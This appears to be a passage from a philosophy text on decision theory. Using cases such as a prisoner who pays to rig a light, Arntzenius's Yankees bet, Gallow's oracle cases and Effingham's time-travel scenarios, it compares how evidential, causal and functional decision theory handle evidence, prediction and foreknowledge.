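In Isaacs and Levinstein's case, kidnappers toss a fair coin out of John's sight. They will torture him if it lands tails and release him unharmed if it lands heads. Before he learns the result, they put him through two rounds with a colored light, which is either red or green. The light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads.

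Whenever John sees a red light, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees a red light. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. He cares a little about money and far more about avoiding torture.

Paying can't affect the coin or help him with any later decision. It can only add a red light that means nothing. But if he doesn't pay, the red light is genuine, and he is 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the two lights are either red and red or green and red. If both are red, the second light adds nothing and the probability of torture is 90%. If they are green and red, they cancel out and the probability is 50%. He doesn't know which round he is in, so his overall probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. That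 is lower than if he doesn't pay, so according to EDT, he should pay.

This argument fails if, as some philosophers hold, evidence about one's place in time shouldn't affect beliefs about what the world is like. On that view, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once. The probability of torture is then 0.495 / 0.59, about 84%, whether or not he pays, so under EDT he should keep his dollar. Most philosophers who work on such beliefs reject this view, but Isaacs and Levinstein give a second version of the case that doesn't depend on who is right. In it, another coin toss determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John can't have the same experience twice.

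Imagine 2,000 prisoners in this version, half of whom the coin has condemned.

| | Condemned prisoners who see a dim red light | Other prisoners who see one | Probability of torture for someone who sees one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 945 of 1,000 | 145 of 1,000 | 86.7% |

The rigged lights add 45 sightings to each group, which is proportionally a small increase for the condemned but a large one for the others. A dim red light therefore becomes weaker evidence of torture, and the probability of torture given that light falls by 3.3 percentage points. Even if John expects to pay twice, under EDT he should pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

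CDT assigns torture the same probability whether or not John pays, so it recommends not paying. FDT also recommends not paying, because no output of his decision procedure affects a fair coin. His procedure does affect how often he sees red, but that doesn't benefit him.

John has already observed the red light, so its probability is 1 whatever he does, and EDT doesn't have him try to undo it. His choice affects how strong the light is as evidence about the coin. In this respect his case resembles that of the woman whose evening walk was evidence about the cause of her rash. Unlike the voter who bribed the editor, John doesn't remember whether he has already tampered with the report.

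Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with migraines who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. Buying the false warnings would be foolish, because she would have just as many migraines, and EDT also implies that she shouldn't buy them. But once a warning has arrived, learning that she had bought them would be good news. John is in effect paying now for evidence that he paid before.

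The argument about riches also counts against EDT in this case. Half of those who pay are tortured, as are half of those who don't, and payers lose an average of $1.09. This matters only if such comparisons can show which theory is right, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that followers of EDT can't use them to show this. In his example, a player sees a coin toss and says "up" or "down" to a demon, who has predicted her strategy and must guess how the coin landed. On heads, she says "up", which earns 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if it doesn't. On tails, EDT has her say "down", because this earns 44, while "up" would earn 34 on average. But her answer then reveals how the coin landed, so the demon always guesses correctly and she never gets the 400. She averages 42, whereas someone who follows Gallow's theory always says "up" and averages 127.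 Weatherson concludes only that evidentialists can't appeal to riches, since almost any theory does better than its rivals in some cases.

### How a defender of EDT could reply

Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich" for a theory that recommends tampering directly with one's beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but say that paying for the red light is a mistake whatever we call it. They also think the usual defense based on inner evidence fails here, because John's choice matters, not how inclined he felt to make it.

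A more promising reply is to question the link between John's choices. When he sees a dim red light, paying lowers his probability of torture only because it suggests that he also pays on *bright* ones, and so may have rigged this light in the previous round. Isaacs and Levinstein say, without showing the calculation, that he would prefer paying on every red light to paying only on some. Their probabilities suggest otherwise, because for someone looking at a dim red light, a plan to pay only on bright ones gives the same 86.7% and saves a dollar. The case therefore needs the stipulation that John always makes the same choice.

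A defender could deny that a choice made after one observation is evidence about choices made after another. Vincent Conitzer considers this reply and finds it unappealing in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), which describes a set of bets that guarantees a loss for followers of EDT. We could also add to the case that a brain scan has shown that color has no influence on how the agent decides. Her choices in white rooms would then plainly be evidence about her choices in black ones. The same addition would work for dim and bright lights.

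I think the best reply is to keep EDT's way of ranking options but give up updating. Before any light comes on, John's probability of torture is 50% whether his policy is to pay or not, and paying costs him $1.09 on average. An evidentialist who judges policies by those earlier probabilities doesn't pay. She can still take one box in Newcomb's problem, where the probability of a full box depends on her policy.

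An example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) is independent evidence that updating and EDT combine badly. An agent wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. At each waking, she can choose Left, which pays $5 on heads, or Right, which pays $2 per waking on tails. Beforehand, Left has an expected value of $2.50 and Right $2. But if, when she wakes, she gives tails a probability of two thirds because it involves two wakings, Right becomes the better choice under EDT. Its value includes the winnings from both wakings, so it is worth 2/3 × $4 = $2.67, while Left is worth 1/3 × $5 = $1.67. She has counted the second waking twice, once in her probabilities and once in her payoffs.

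A drawback of giving up updating is that the agent then also hands over $100 in counterfactual mugging. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, would rather keep both EDT and updating. He argues that a loss visible only from an earlier standpoint is no objection to someone who doesn't occupy that standpoint now. If John can bind himself before the first light, he should bind himself not to pay. If he hasn't, then once he sees red he should act on the evidence he has. DiGiovanni cites Brian Hedden's comparison of one person at different times to separate people, who can each act rationally and still produce a result that is worse for all of them. This reply is consistent, but it accepts that John should pay, the verdict that made the case look damaging.

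Jesse Clifton draws the opposite lesson from a similar case. An agent who cares only about how much money reaches a charity can donate $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She plans to make 1,000 copies of herself if she wins, each unable to tell whether the ticket has won. If she weights possibilities by how many people in them share her experience, her probability of having won is 10.01 / 11, or 91%. EDT then values the plan at $91 and recommends it over donating the $10. Clifton blames EDT's management of the news, not the updating, and would consider a theory like FDT that evaluates acts by what would happen if the agent chose them. Giving up updating also blocks the plan, because the ticket is worth only $1 by her original probabilities. So we can't decide from this case or John's which of the two changes to make.

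## An announcement made before you act

A forecast published before an election, unlike a report printed the morning after, can affect the result because voters may read it and change their plans. Some move towards the likely winner (a bandwagon effect) and others towards the likely loser (an underdog effect). A pollster can allow for these effects and publish a forecast that is right by more than luck, even though voters will react to the adjusted figure. Herbert Simon showed this for elections in 1954, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed it for public predictions in general the same year.

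Suppose a candidate's share of the vote depends on the share p that the pollster publishes, and write f(p) for the actual share. The forecast is true if f(p) = p. Take the underdog effect

f(p) = 0.75 − 0.3p.

If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 57%. If the pollster publishes 57% instead, the candidate gets 57.9%. To find the forecast p that voters' reactions will make true, we solve p = 0.75 − 0.3p, which gives p = 0.75 / 1.3, or about 57.7%.

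Such a forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. The gap f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because nobody gets less than 0% of the vote, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because nobody gets more than 100%. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero for some p, and that p is a true forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the shares of three candidates.

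The proof doesn't show how to find the figure, which requires knowing f, or guarantee that there is only one. Suppose the candidate gets 45% of the vote after any forecast up to 48% and 55% after any forecast of 52% or more, with the share rising steadily in between. Forecasts of 45%, 50% and 55% would then all come true, so the pollster could decide the election by choosing which accurate forecast to publish.

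### The contrary agent

If the vote does not vary continuously with the published forecast, there may be no true forecast. For example, if the candidate gets 55% after any forecast up to 50% and 45% after any higher one, every figure the pollster could publish is wrong.

A person choosing between two acts is like this electorate, because her act can't vary by degrees with the forecast's confidence. Suppose a predictor must tell her whether she will raise her hand. If she would raise it whatever she heard, only "you will" would be true. If she would keep it down whatever she heard, only "you won't" would be true. If she would do as the predictor said, either announcement would be true. If she would do the opposite, neither would be true.

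This contrary agent isn't paradoxical, since an electrician could wire a lamp to turn off whenever it received the signal "on." But a predictor who has to give her a yes-or-no answer can't be infallible. The predictor might still know exactly how she would react to each announcement, and could tell a third person what she will do or write it down in a sealed envelope. The predictor could also announce a probability to her. If she does whatever the predictor calls less likely, and tosses a fair coin on hearing "50%," then "50%" is accurate, though it tells her very little.

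An infallible predictor can therefore tell some agents what they will do, but not others. A description of such a case has to specify how the listener would respond to the prediction, as well as how accurate the predictor is. If one listener in ten does the opposite of whatever is predicted, even a fallible predictor who must always answer yes or no can't be right more than 90% of the time.

### A bet on the Yankees

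An announcement can concern the result of an act without naming the act. In an example from *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007), Mary must bet on one of two baseball teams before each game in a long series. The Yankees win 90% of the games.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | gains $1 | loses $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | loses $1 | gains $2 |

The expected value of betting on the Yankees is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and that of betting on the Red Sox is −$0.70, so EDT and CDT both recommend the Yankees. But before Mary places each bet, a perfect predictor of her choices and the games' results tells her whether she will win it.

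If Mary hears that she will win her bet, she is sure to gain $1 given that she bets on the Yankees and $2 given that she bets on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she is sure to lose $2 given that she bets on the Yankees and $1 given that she bets on the Red Sox. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox after either message. Since the Red Sox lose nine games out of ten, someone who follows EDT loses an average of 70 cents per game. According to Arntzenius, CDT keeps the probability of a Yankees win at 0.9 for both bets, because Mary can't affect the game. It therefore recommends the Yankees every time, for an average gain of 70 cents per game.

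Arntzenius points out that even without a predictor, Mary could reach EDT's answer by bad reasoning. She could reason that she will either win or lose her bet, and that the Red Sox bet leaves her a dollar better off in both cases. This is a mistake because whether she wins depends on which bet she places. The student who saw no point in studying made the same mistake. With the predictor, Mary already knows that she will win, which seems to remove the mistake.

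Once she has heard the message, she gives it a probability of 1 whichever bet she considers. But her bet is now perfect evidence about the game. If the message was that she will win, the Yankees are certain to win given that she bets on them, and certain to lose given that she bets on the Red Sox. Her choice therefore seems to settle who wins. This happens because the message tells her only whether her bet matches the result. Similarly, if someone tosses two coins out of sight and truthfully reports that they match, how one coin landed becomes perfect evidence of how the other did, though it was no evidence before the report.

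A causal theorist will add that the message is about the bet Mary will actually place. If she is going to bet on the Yankees and win, a bet on the Red Sox would have lost. A LessWrong post about this case states the principle in its title, *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*.

Arntzenius offers the case as an answer to the "why aren't you rich?" argument against CDT. It also shows a follower of EDT violating the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He calls this principle Piaf's maxim, after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien." Before the message, Mary prefers the Yankees, but she knows she will prefer the Red Sox whatever she hears. She would pay up to $1.40 per game to stop the predictor from telling her anything, for much the same reason that EDT recommended paying not to look into the opaque box.

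### Which messages could be true

CDT's gain of 70 cents depends on an assumption Arntzenius makes in a footnote, that the bettor has no beliefs about which bet she will place. Wells drops this assumption in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. If p is her probability that the Yankees win, CDT values betting on them at 3p − 2 and betting on the Red Sox at 2 − 3p, so it favors the Yankees only if p is above two thirds.

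Now suppose she hears that she will lose. The Yankees then win only if she bets on the Red Sox, so the more confident she is that she will bet on the Yankees, the less likely they are to win. Once that confidence passes one third, CDT recommends the Red Sox, but if she then becomes confident of that bet, CDT recommends the Yankees again. She is in the same position as the traveler in Death in Damascus. Wells concludes that a causal theorist who understands this would also pay a small fee to silence the predictor, and would end up no richer than an evidentialist who did the same.

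The contrary agent also reappears here. Consider each policy Mary might have for responding to the two messages.

| If she hears "win" | If she hears "lose" | True message when the Yankees win | True message when the Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | Yankees | "win" | "lose" |
| Red Sox | Red Sox | "lose" | "win" |
| Yankees | Red Sox | either | neither |
| Red Sox | Yankees | neither | either |

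If the Red Sox are going to win, anything the predictor announces to a bettor with the third policy will be false. If the predictor tells her she will win, she bets on the Yankees and loses, and if it tells her she will lose, she bets on the Red Sox and wins. So if the predictor has to speak before every game and can never be wrong, only a bettor who ignores the messages is consistent with the case. Of the two remaining policies, always betting on the Yankees has a prior expected value of $0.70 and always betting on the Red Sox has one of −$0.70, so UDT recommends always betting on the Yankees.

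### Whether the bettors are in the same position

Ahmed and Price (2011) raise two objections in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*. One is that the example is subtly incoherent, for reasons connected with Dummett's discussion of bringing about the past. The table gives this some support. Mary is supposed to deliberate freely after hearing the message, but the predictor can be infallible only if the message makes no difference to her bet. Dummett's chief had a similar difficulty when he tried to treat a report on the hunters as independent of whether he would dance.

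The example also works with a fallible predictor. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever bet Mary places and whichever team wins. Under EDT, after a message that she will win, the Red Sox bet is worth about $1.75 and the Yankees bet about $1.00. After a message that she will lose, the Red Sox bet is worth about −$1.00 and the Yankees bet about −$1.75. EDT therefore still recommends the Red Sox every time, and a bettor who follows it still loses 70 cents per game on average.

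Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong group of bets. Wells explains that we should compare bettors who have heard the same message. Among those who hear that they will win, Red Sox bettors gain $2 and Yankees bettors gain $1. Among those who hear that they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose $1 and Yankees bettors lose $2. So the evidentialists do better in both groups.

This is correct, but they still end up poorer. Over 1,000 games, someone who always bets on the Red Sox hears good news 100 times and bad news 900 times, and loses $900 − $200 = $700. Someone who always bets on the Yankees hears good news 900 times and bad news 100 times, and gains $700. The Red Sox bettor does a dollar better than the Yankees bettor after either message, but hears bad news nine times as often as the Yankees bettor does.

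The reply therefore compares Red Sox bettors and Yankees bettors who have the same information but are at different games. Two people who bet on different teams in the same game never hear the same message from a perfect predictor. If we group bettors by message, everyone in the "win" group who bet on the Red Sox was at a game the Red Sox won, and everyone who bet on the Yankees was at a game the Yankees won. If we group them by the result of the game instead, the Yankees bettors end up $2 ahead of the Red Sox bettors in 90% of games and $4 behind them in 10%.

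Schwarz argues in *Why ain'cha rich?* that neither way of grouping agents is neutral. Ahmed groups them by their information at the time of choice, which amounts to judging a decision rule by whether it agrees with EDT. Schwarz holds fixed everything outside the agent's control, and admits that he has no independent justification for this either. The reply does show that EDT never does worse by its own standard, but a causal theorist has no reason to accept that standard.

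Wells tries to construct a fairer test. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent has to take the box, either for free or for $3,000, though paying is pointless. A reliable predictor has predicted which she will do and controls a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the predictor expected her to take it for free, and off if it holds the invoice and the predictor expected her to pay. In the other two cases, another coin toss determines whether it is on. She may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

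Suppose she looks and the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and she pays for the box, it must contain the check, so paying is worth $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the invoice, so it is worth only $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. EDT therefore recommends paying the pointless $3,000 whatever she sees, for an average loss of $2,000. She can foresee this, so EDT recommends paying the $2,000 fee instead and then taking the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000.

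Grouping agents by their information helps EDT less here, because nobody has seen the light when they decide whether to look at it, and everyone has the same even chance of a check. A defender could say that the evidentialist, unlike the causal theorist, knows she would pay for the box if she looked, and that she would do better if she could bind herself in advance. Wells answers that the causal theorist avoids the loss without binding herself. This case seems a stronger argument against EDT than the Yankees case, because the evidentialist's only disadvantage comes from what EDT would recommend after she looked.

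### Foreknowledge and causal decision theory

Lewis thought that decisions made with foreknowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems." In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that they create no new problem for CDT. Some of these supposed problems are not problems, some are problems for our theories of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and the rest are familiar problems for CDT that also arise without foreknowledge. In Gallow's cases, the announcements come from an oracle who perceives the future and is generally accurate.

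His example of a case that is no problem has the same structure as the bet on the Yankees. On Christmas Eve, two wrapped gifts are under the tree, one for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent can put a sticker on either gift, and the oracle tells her that the gift she puts it on contains the toy. EDT recommends putting the sticker on her own gift. So does a theory proposed by Christopher Hitchcock, in which the agent first supposes the act and then takes account of what the oracle said. CDT is indifferent, since the sticker doesn't change what either gift contains.

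Gallow defends this indifference with a version of the friend behind the box. Suppose the sister is choosing instead and would have to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, while the agent can see inside both gifts. Whatever the agent sees, paying the $90 would gain her sister nothing. Huw Price instead concludes from such cases that what counts as a cause depends on the perspective of someone deciding what to do.

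In the case that Gallow blames on theories of what would have happened, an agent is offered a bet on a fair coin. The bet costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, a net gain of $100. The oracle tells her the coin will land tails. If CDT uses the coin's 50% chance of heads, betting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25 whatever the oracle says, so CDT recommends a bet she knows she will lose. Jack Spencer responds that anyone who really has such foreknowledge can't also think the chance is still 50%.

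Gallow accepts the 50% chance but denies that CDT should use it here. If someone declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, we say that she would have won, not that she would have had a 50% chance of winning. Her bet has no influence on the coin, so we hold the result fixed when we imagine her betting. By the same rule, the foreknown bet is worth −$50, so CDT recommends declining it. Gallow reads Lewis's own version of CDT as using the chance, so this defense would require changing that version.

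In Gallow's next case, the agent must toss one of two coins, and the chance of heads depends on which she chooses. The black coin lands heads two thirds of the time, and the white coin lands tails two thirds of the time. If she tosses the black coin, she gains $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she tosses the white coin, she neither gains nor loses anything. The oracle tells her that the coin she tosses will land tails.

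It seems obvious that she should toss the white coin. But if she does, the oracle's message was about the white coin and tells her nothing about how the black one would have landed. Tossing the black coin would have been worth 2/3 × 90 − 1/3 × 90 = $30. If c is her probability of tossing the black coin, CDT values tossing it at

−90c + 30(1 − c) = 30 − 120c,

and values tossing the white coin at 0. It therefore recommends the black coin if c is below 25% and the white coin if c is above 25%. Gallow thinks this instability is a real fault, but it is the fault already familiar from Death in Damascus.

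In another case, a pauper is going into battle tomorrow and can spend his savings on armor. He has a 90% chance of surviving with armor and a 10% chance without it. The oracle tells him that he will survive. If his life is worth 10 to him and his savings are worth 1, CDT values buying at 9 + c and not buying at 11 − 9c, where c is now his probability of buying. It recommends buying if c is above 20% and not buying if c is below that, so it supports whichever choice he is confident of making.

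Gallow argues that the pauper knows he will survive, but not that he will survive whatever he does. If he is going to buy the armor, the armor is probably what saves his life. So he can't reason, like the fatalist in the air raid, that he should keep his money because he is going to survive.

EDT recommends not buying the armor, since he is certain to survive either way and the armor costs him his savings. If the oracle announced his death, EDT would also recommend keeping the money. So if 1,000 paupers follow EDT and the oracle truthfully tells each of them his fate, none buys armor and about 900 die. If they all ignored the oracle and bought armor, about 100 would die. A defender of EDT could again compare only paupers who heard the same message, but that comparison is harder to accept when lives are at stake.

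The revised theory that Gallow proposes elsewhere removes the instability by comparing each act with its alternative on the supposition that the agent has chosen that act. It scores the white coin −30 and the black coin −90, so it recommends the white coin. It scores buying the armor +8 and not buying it +2, so it recommends buying. In the Yankees case, however, it agrees with EDT and recommends the Red Sox bet whichever message Mary receives. After a message that she will win, the Yankees bet scores 1 − (−1) = 2 and the Red Sox bet scores 2 − (−2) = 4. After a message that she will lose, the Yankees bet scores −4 and the Red Sox bet −2. Given the message, her bet is evidence of which team will win, and therefore of how much better it is than the other bet, and the theory scores each bet by that difference. So a causal theorist who adopts the theory to avoid CDT's instability also loses 70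 cents per game.

Gallow's last group of cases concerns announcements that the agent will do something foolish. She can take $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her that she will take the $1. Reuben Stern has proposed holding foreknowledge fixed when evaluating acts, but it is unclear how to evaluate taking the $100 while holding fixed that she doesn't take it. If the oracle instead says only that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes, Stern's theory gives both options the same value, so it still permits her to take the $1.

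Gallow thinks she should take the $100. As she finds herself reaching for it, she should conclude that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembers the message. Likewise, someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting can't use that knowledge to justify staying in bed, because he would no longer know he was going to miss the meeting if he got up. This advice makes sense because Gallow's oracle can be wrong. An infallible oracle could not tell someone who would always follow the advice that she was going to take the $1.

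## A newspaper brought back from the future

A report from the future can describe someone without naming her, so a reader may be able to make herself fit the description. Daniel Nolan devised such a case, which Nikk Effingham calls THUMBS and discusses in *Time Travel: Probability and Impossibility* (2020). An agent travels back to an archaeological dig where people keep whatever they find, and she badly wants a particular statue. She has the remains of tomorrow's newspaper, which is probably but not certainly accurate. It reports that a person with one thumb will find the statue, but everyone at the dig seems to have two. She values the statue more than a thumb, and she could cut one off with the hedge clippers she has.

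Effingham thinks that she should cut off a thumb and that even a causal decision theorist should agree. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, reply that a causal decision theorist can reasonably keep both thumbs.

### What the missing thumb indicates

Suppose there are 20 diggers, all equally likely to find the statue, and the other 19 will keep both thumbs. The newspaper is right about the finder's thumbs 95% of the time. Let R be its report that the finder has one thumb.

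If the agent keeps both thumbs, R is a mistake whoever finds the statue. It gives her no information about who that will be, so her chance of finding it is still 5%. If she cuts one off, R is true if she finds the statue and false if anyone else does. By Bayes' rule,

P(she finds it | R & she cuts) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.5.

The odds against her finding the statue were 19 to 1, and the report now favors her by 19 to 1, so her chances are even. The words on the page are the same whatever she does, and cutting off her thumb changes only whom they are likely to describe.

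Suppose the statue is worth 1,000 to her and a thumb 100. EDT values cutting at 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 and not cutting at 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so it recommends cutting. If losing a thumb doesn't help her find the statue, CDT uses the same probability of finding it for both options. Cutting is then worth 100 less than not cutting, so CDT recommends keeping the thumb, just as it gave no reason to put Gallow's sticker on one's own gift.

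Among people who have read R, half of those who cut find the statue, compared with one in 20 of those who don't. But people who cut don't find more statues overall. The table compares two policies over 10,000 digs.

| | Never cut | Cut after reading R |
|---|---|---|
| Digs where she finds the statue | 500 | 500 |
| Digs where she reads R and finds it | 25 | 475 |
| Digs where she reads R and someone else finds it | 475 | 475 |
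| Thumbs lost | 0 | 950 |
| Average value per dig | 50 | 40.5 |

One figure in the table depends on an extra assumption. If she is going to find the statue and would cut off her thumbs after reading R, then either R or a report that the finder has two thumbs would turn out true, because she would cut after reading the first and not after reading the second. The story doesn't specify how often each report would appear. The table assumes that R appears in 95% of these digs, which matches the calculation above. Whatever the proportion, she loses her thumbs by cutting and finds no extra statues, so UDT recommends keeping them. FDT does too, because her decision procedure affects what the newspaper prints about her but not who finds the statue.

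### Causing what one has already read

If she cuts off her thumb and finds the statue, a reporter sees her hand and writes that the finder has one thumb. Her act then helps cause the sentence she read before acting. Reading it also helped cause her act, so the causes form a loop. She hasn't changed the newspaper, which contained those words when she first saw it. But if she had kept both thumbs and found the statue, the newspaper would probably have contained different words.

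CDT can account for this influence on observed evidence without giving up updating or appealing to logical dependence, but it has to let the past vary when we imagine a different choice. The blog post *Non-Backtracking Backward Counterfactuals* gives the example of Tina, who decides in 2025 to travel to 1927 and arrives there. We want to say that if she had chosen 1928, she would have arrived in 1928. That is true only if a world where she chooses 1928 and arrives in 1928 is more like the actual world than one where she chooses 1928 and still arrives in 1927. If a theory always held the past fixed, it would imply that her decision made no difference to her arrival.

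The agent can affect whether R is true, so, like Dummett's chief, she can't judge how much to trust it without considering what she is about to do. But influencing the report is not the same as influencing the statue, and nothing so far suggests that she can affect who digs in the right place.

In Effingham's higher-stakes case, WAR, an older version of Nikk appears, dying of radiation sickness, and says a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change what happens, so war looks likely. But a friend could torture or hypnotize the younger Nikk into believing a war had happened, poison him with polonium and send him back in time. The visitor would then be sincere but mistaken. Effingham thinks the friend should do this.

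In Nacho Vigalondo's film *Timecrimes* (2007), Hector sees a woman who looks like his wife fall from a roof. He travels back in time, disguises another woman as his wife and arranges for her to be on the roof at the right moment, and she turns out to be the woman he saw fall.

Hector and Nikk's friend both leave the observation unchanged but give it a different cause. According to Bourne and Caddick Bourne, this makes it hard to separate influencing one's evidence from influencing the events behind it. Lewis relied on that distinction when he criticized managing the news. The distinction still seems usable. Hector disguises the other woman and so causes the fall he saw to be the other woman's. Whether this also saves his wife depends on what would have happened to her otherwise.

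The same question arises in WAR. Suppose the chance of war was 10% before anyone arrived, and that Nikk always comes back if there is a war, but in peacetime comes back only if his friend deceives him. Consider 1,000 possible histories in which the friend would carry out the plan if a visitor came and no war followed. War breaks out in 100 of them. In each of the other 900, there are two consistent possibilities: the visit leads to the deception that causes it, or there is no visit and no deception.

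There are 100 wars whether all 900 contain the loop or only nine do. If all 900 do, only 10% of visits come from a real war. If only nine do, about 92% do. The friend's willingness to deceive Nikk therefore makes a visit weaker evidence of war, much as buying false migraine warnings made each warning weaker evidence of a migraine. Effingham is right that the loop is consistent, but its consistency doesn't determine its probability, and EDT's advice depends on that probability.

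### Effingham's argument that the outcome depends on the act

Effingham argues that in time-travel cases, the statue and the peace really depend on the agent's choice, so CDT should agree with EDT. Causal theorists can accept this argument without accepting good news as a reason for acting.

The argument starts with a bet, in a case called AUTOINFANTICIDAL. Nikk plans to travel to 1930 and kill his grandfather, Pappy. You are certain that Nikk is healthy and determined, that Pappy really is his grandfather, and that Pappy won't rise from the dead. A bookmaker offers odds of ten million to one that Nikk will succeed. If an ordinary killer with the same advantages would succeed 90% of the time, a $1 bet at that probability would have an expected value of about $9 million. But Nikk exists, so Pappy survived, and the bet is certain to lose.

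Philosophers usually decide what would have happened if an event had occurred by considering the closest possible worlds where it does occur, meaning those most like the actual world. If we judge closeness by holding fixed Nikk's health, skill and gun, he would kill Pappy if he tried, but if we hold fixed Pappy's survival, he would fail. Effingham argues that the second way of judging closeness must guide choice, since taking the bet would be foolish.

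Nikk's failure might require a freak accident, such as a well-kept gun jamming. Lewis held that remarkable coincidences make a world more distant. Effingham can accept this, but he ranks every metaphysically impossible world, one that could not have existed, as more distant still. A referee suggested a million simultaneous bets on a million such killings, which would take a million accidents to prevent. Bourne and Caddick Bourne note that Effingham can give the same answer, since even that many coincidences are possible and a successful killing is not.

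Kristie Miller explains the view of probability behind this in *Time Travel* (2021), her review of the book. Effingham gives Nikk's success the same objective chance as a similar killing without time travel, but says our degree of belief that Nikk will succeed should be zero.

He applies the ordering to another case, PLAGUE. An agent can give up 20 to trick an enemy into trying to use a time machine. The enemy's death would be worth 1,000 to her, and his successful use of the machine would be worth −10,000. The machine works perfectly, and only an extremely improbable event next week could stop him, by releasing a virus that would kill him before he uses it. She cannot affect the chance of that event.

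Tricking him is worth nearly −10,020 by the ordinary chances. But Effingham argues that most kinds of backward time travel are impossible, and that the remaining kinds would require coincidences more remarkable than the virus. So if she tricked the enemy, the virus would kill him, making the trick worth 1,000 − 20 = 980. If she didn't, the virus almost certainly wouldn't appear. Its appearance therefore depends counterfactually on the trick.

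Effingham grants that there is no "biff" (a physical push, like one snooker ball hitting another) between the trick and the virus. But he thinks this counterfactual dependence either is causal dependence or should replace it in such cases.

Miller imagines that people prepare 1,000 time machines, each with a 1% chance of failing. If none of them ever works, a single catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance is a far likelier explanation than 1,000 independent failures, which have a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Effingham concludes that we should decide not to travel in time, to avoid bringing about such a catastrophe.

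### Where the argument breaks down

The bet in AUTOINFANTICIDAL doesn't establish how to order worlds. The bettor isn't the killer, and her bet doesn't affect his attempt. She knows he will fail, so CDT gives his success a probability of zero, whatever we say about what would have happened.

In a journal issue that opens with Garrett and Joaquin's *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2026), Brian Garrett describes a garden gate that stood open all day on 1 May 1921. A time traveler strolls past it that day. Garrett says the traveler can close the gate, because he has the means, but won't. Someone who knows the gate stayed open should refuse to bet on his closing it, but she doesn't have to think that closing it was impossible.

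PLAGUE is harder for a causal theorist to dismiss, because the agent's own act sets up the attempt. But only half of the dependence seems secure. Suppose she tricks the enemy and the virus kills him. Would he have lived if she hadn't tricked him? Gallow holds fixed a coin that the agent's bet doesn't influence, and we can hold the virus fixed in the same way. The enemy would then have died even without the trick, and she would have saved 20.

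Let c be her probability of tricking him, and suppose Effingham is right that the virus would appear if she did. CDT then values tricking him at 980 and not tricking him at about 1,000c, because the virus appears when she is going to trick him and almost never otherwise. It recommends the trick only if c is below 98%. So an agent who becomes nearly certain that she will trick him has a reason not to. Death in Damascus has the same kind of instability.

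An example by Jenann Ismael supports holding the virus fixed. Price (2026), in *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel*, describes her version of a rocket that sends a probe into the past to prevent its own launch. Pressing a button disables the mechanism. The rocket nearly always works when the button is down and always fails when it is up. The failures therefore match the choices, even though each failure has its own history, unrelated to the button's position.

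Price once argued that the need for such coincidences makes time travel improbable. He now accepts that this begs the question, because we should expect the coincidences if this kind of time travel occurs. He still finds the hypothesis implausible, for more general reasons about which theories are worth adopting.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne object to the step from PLAGUE to THUMBS. If we hold fixed that the finder has one thumb, the agent can't find the statue with both thumbs, so she wouldn't find it if she kept them. But for her finding it to depend on cutting off a thumb, it must also be true that she *would* find it if she cut one off. Another one-thumbed person could find it instead, and losing a thumb wouldn't help her search.

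Effingham could also hold fixed that everyone else has two thumbs. Together with the report, this entails that she finds the statue and has one thumb, as if the newspaper had named her. She could then be pleased about the statue, regret that she will somehow lose a thumb, and leave the clippers alone. Bourne and Caddick Bourne suggest that, on Effingham's account, finding the statue might even cause the loss of the thumb, rather than the loss causing the find.

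This objection seems right, and is even stronger when the newspaper can be wrong. If the report is 95% reliable, it is possible for her to keep both thumbs, find the statue and read a mistaken description of herself, so the ranking of impossible worlds gives her no reason to cut.

### Price's challenge to the causal theorist

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Huw Price (2011) argues more generally that foreknowledge reveals a mistake in how causal theorists understand causation.

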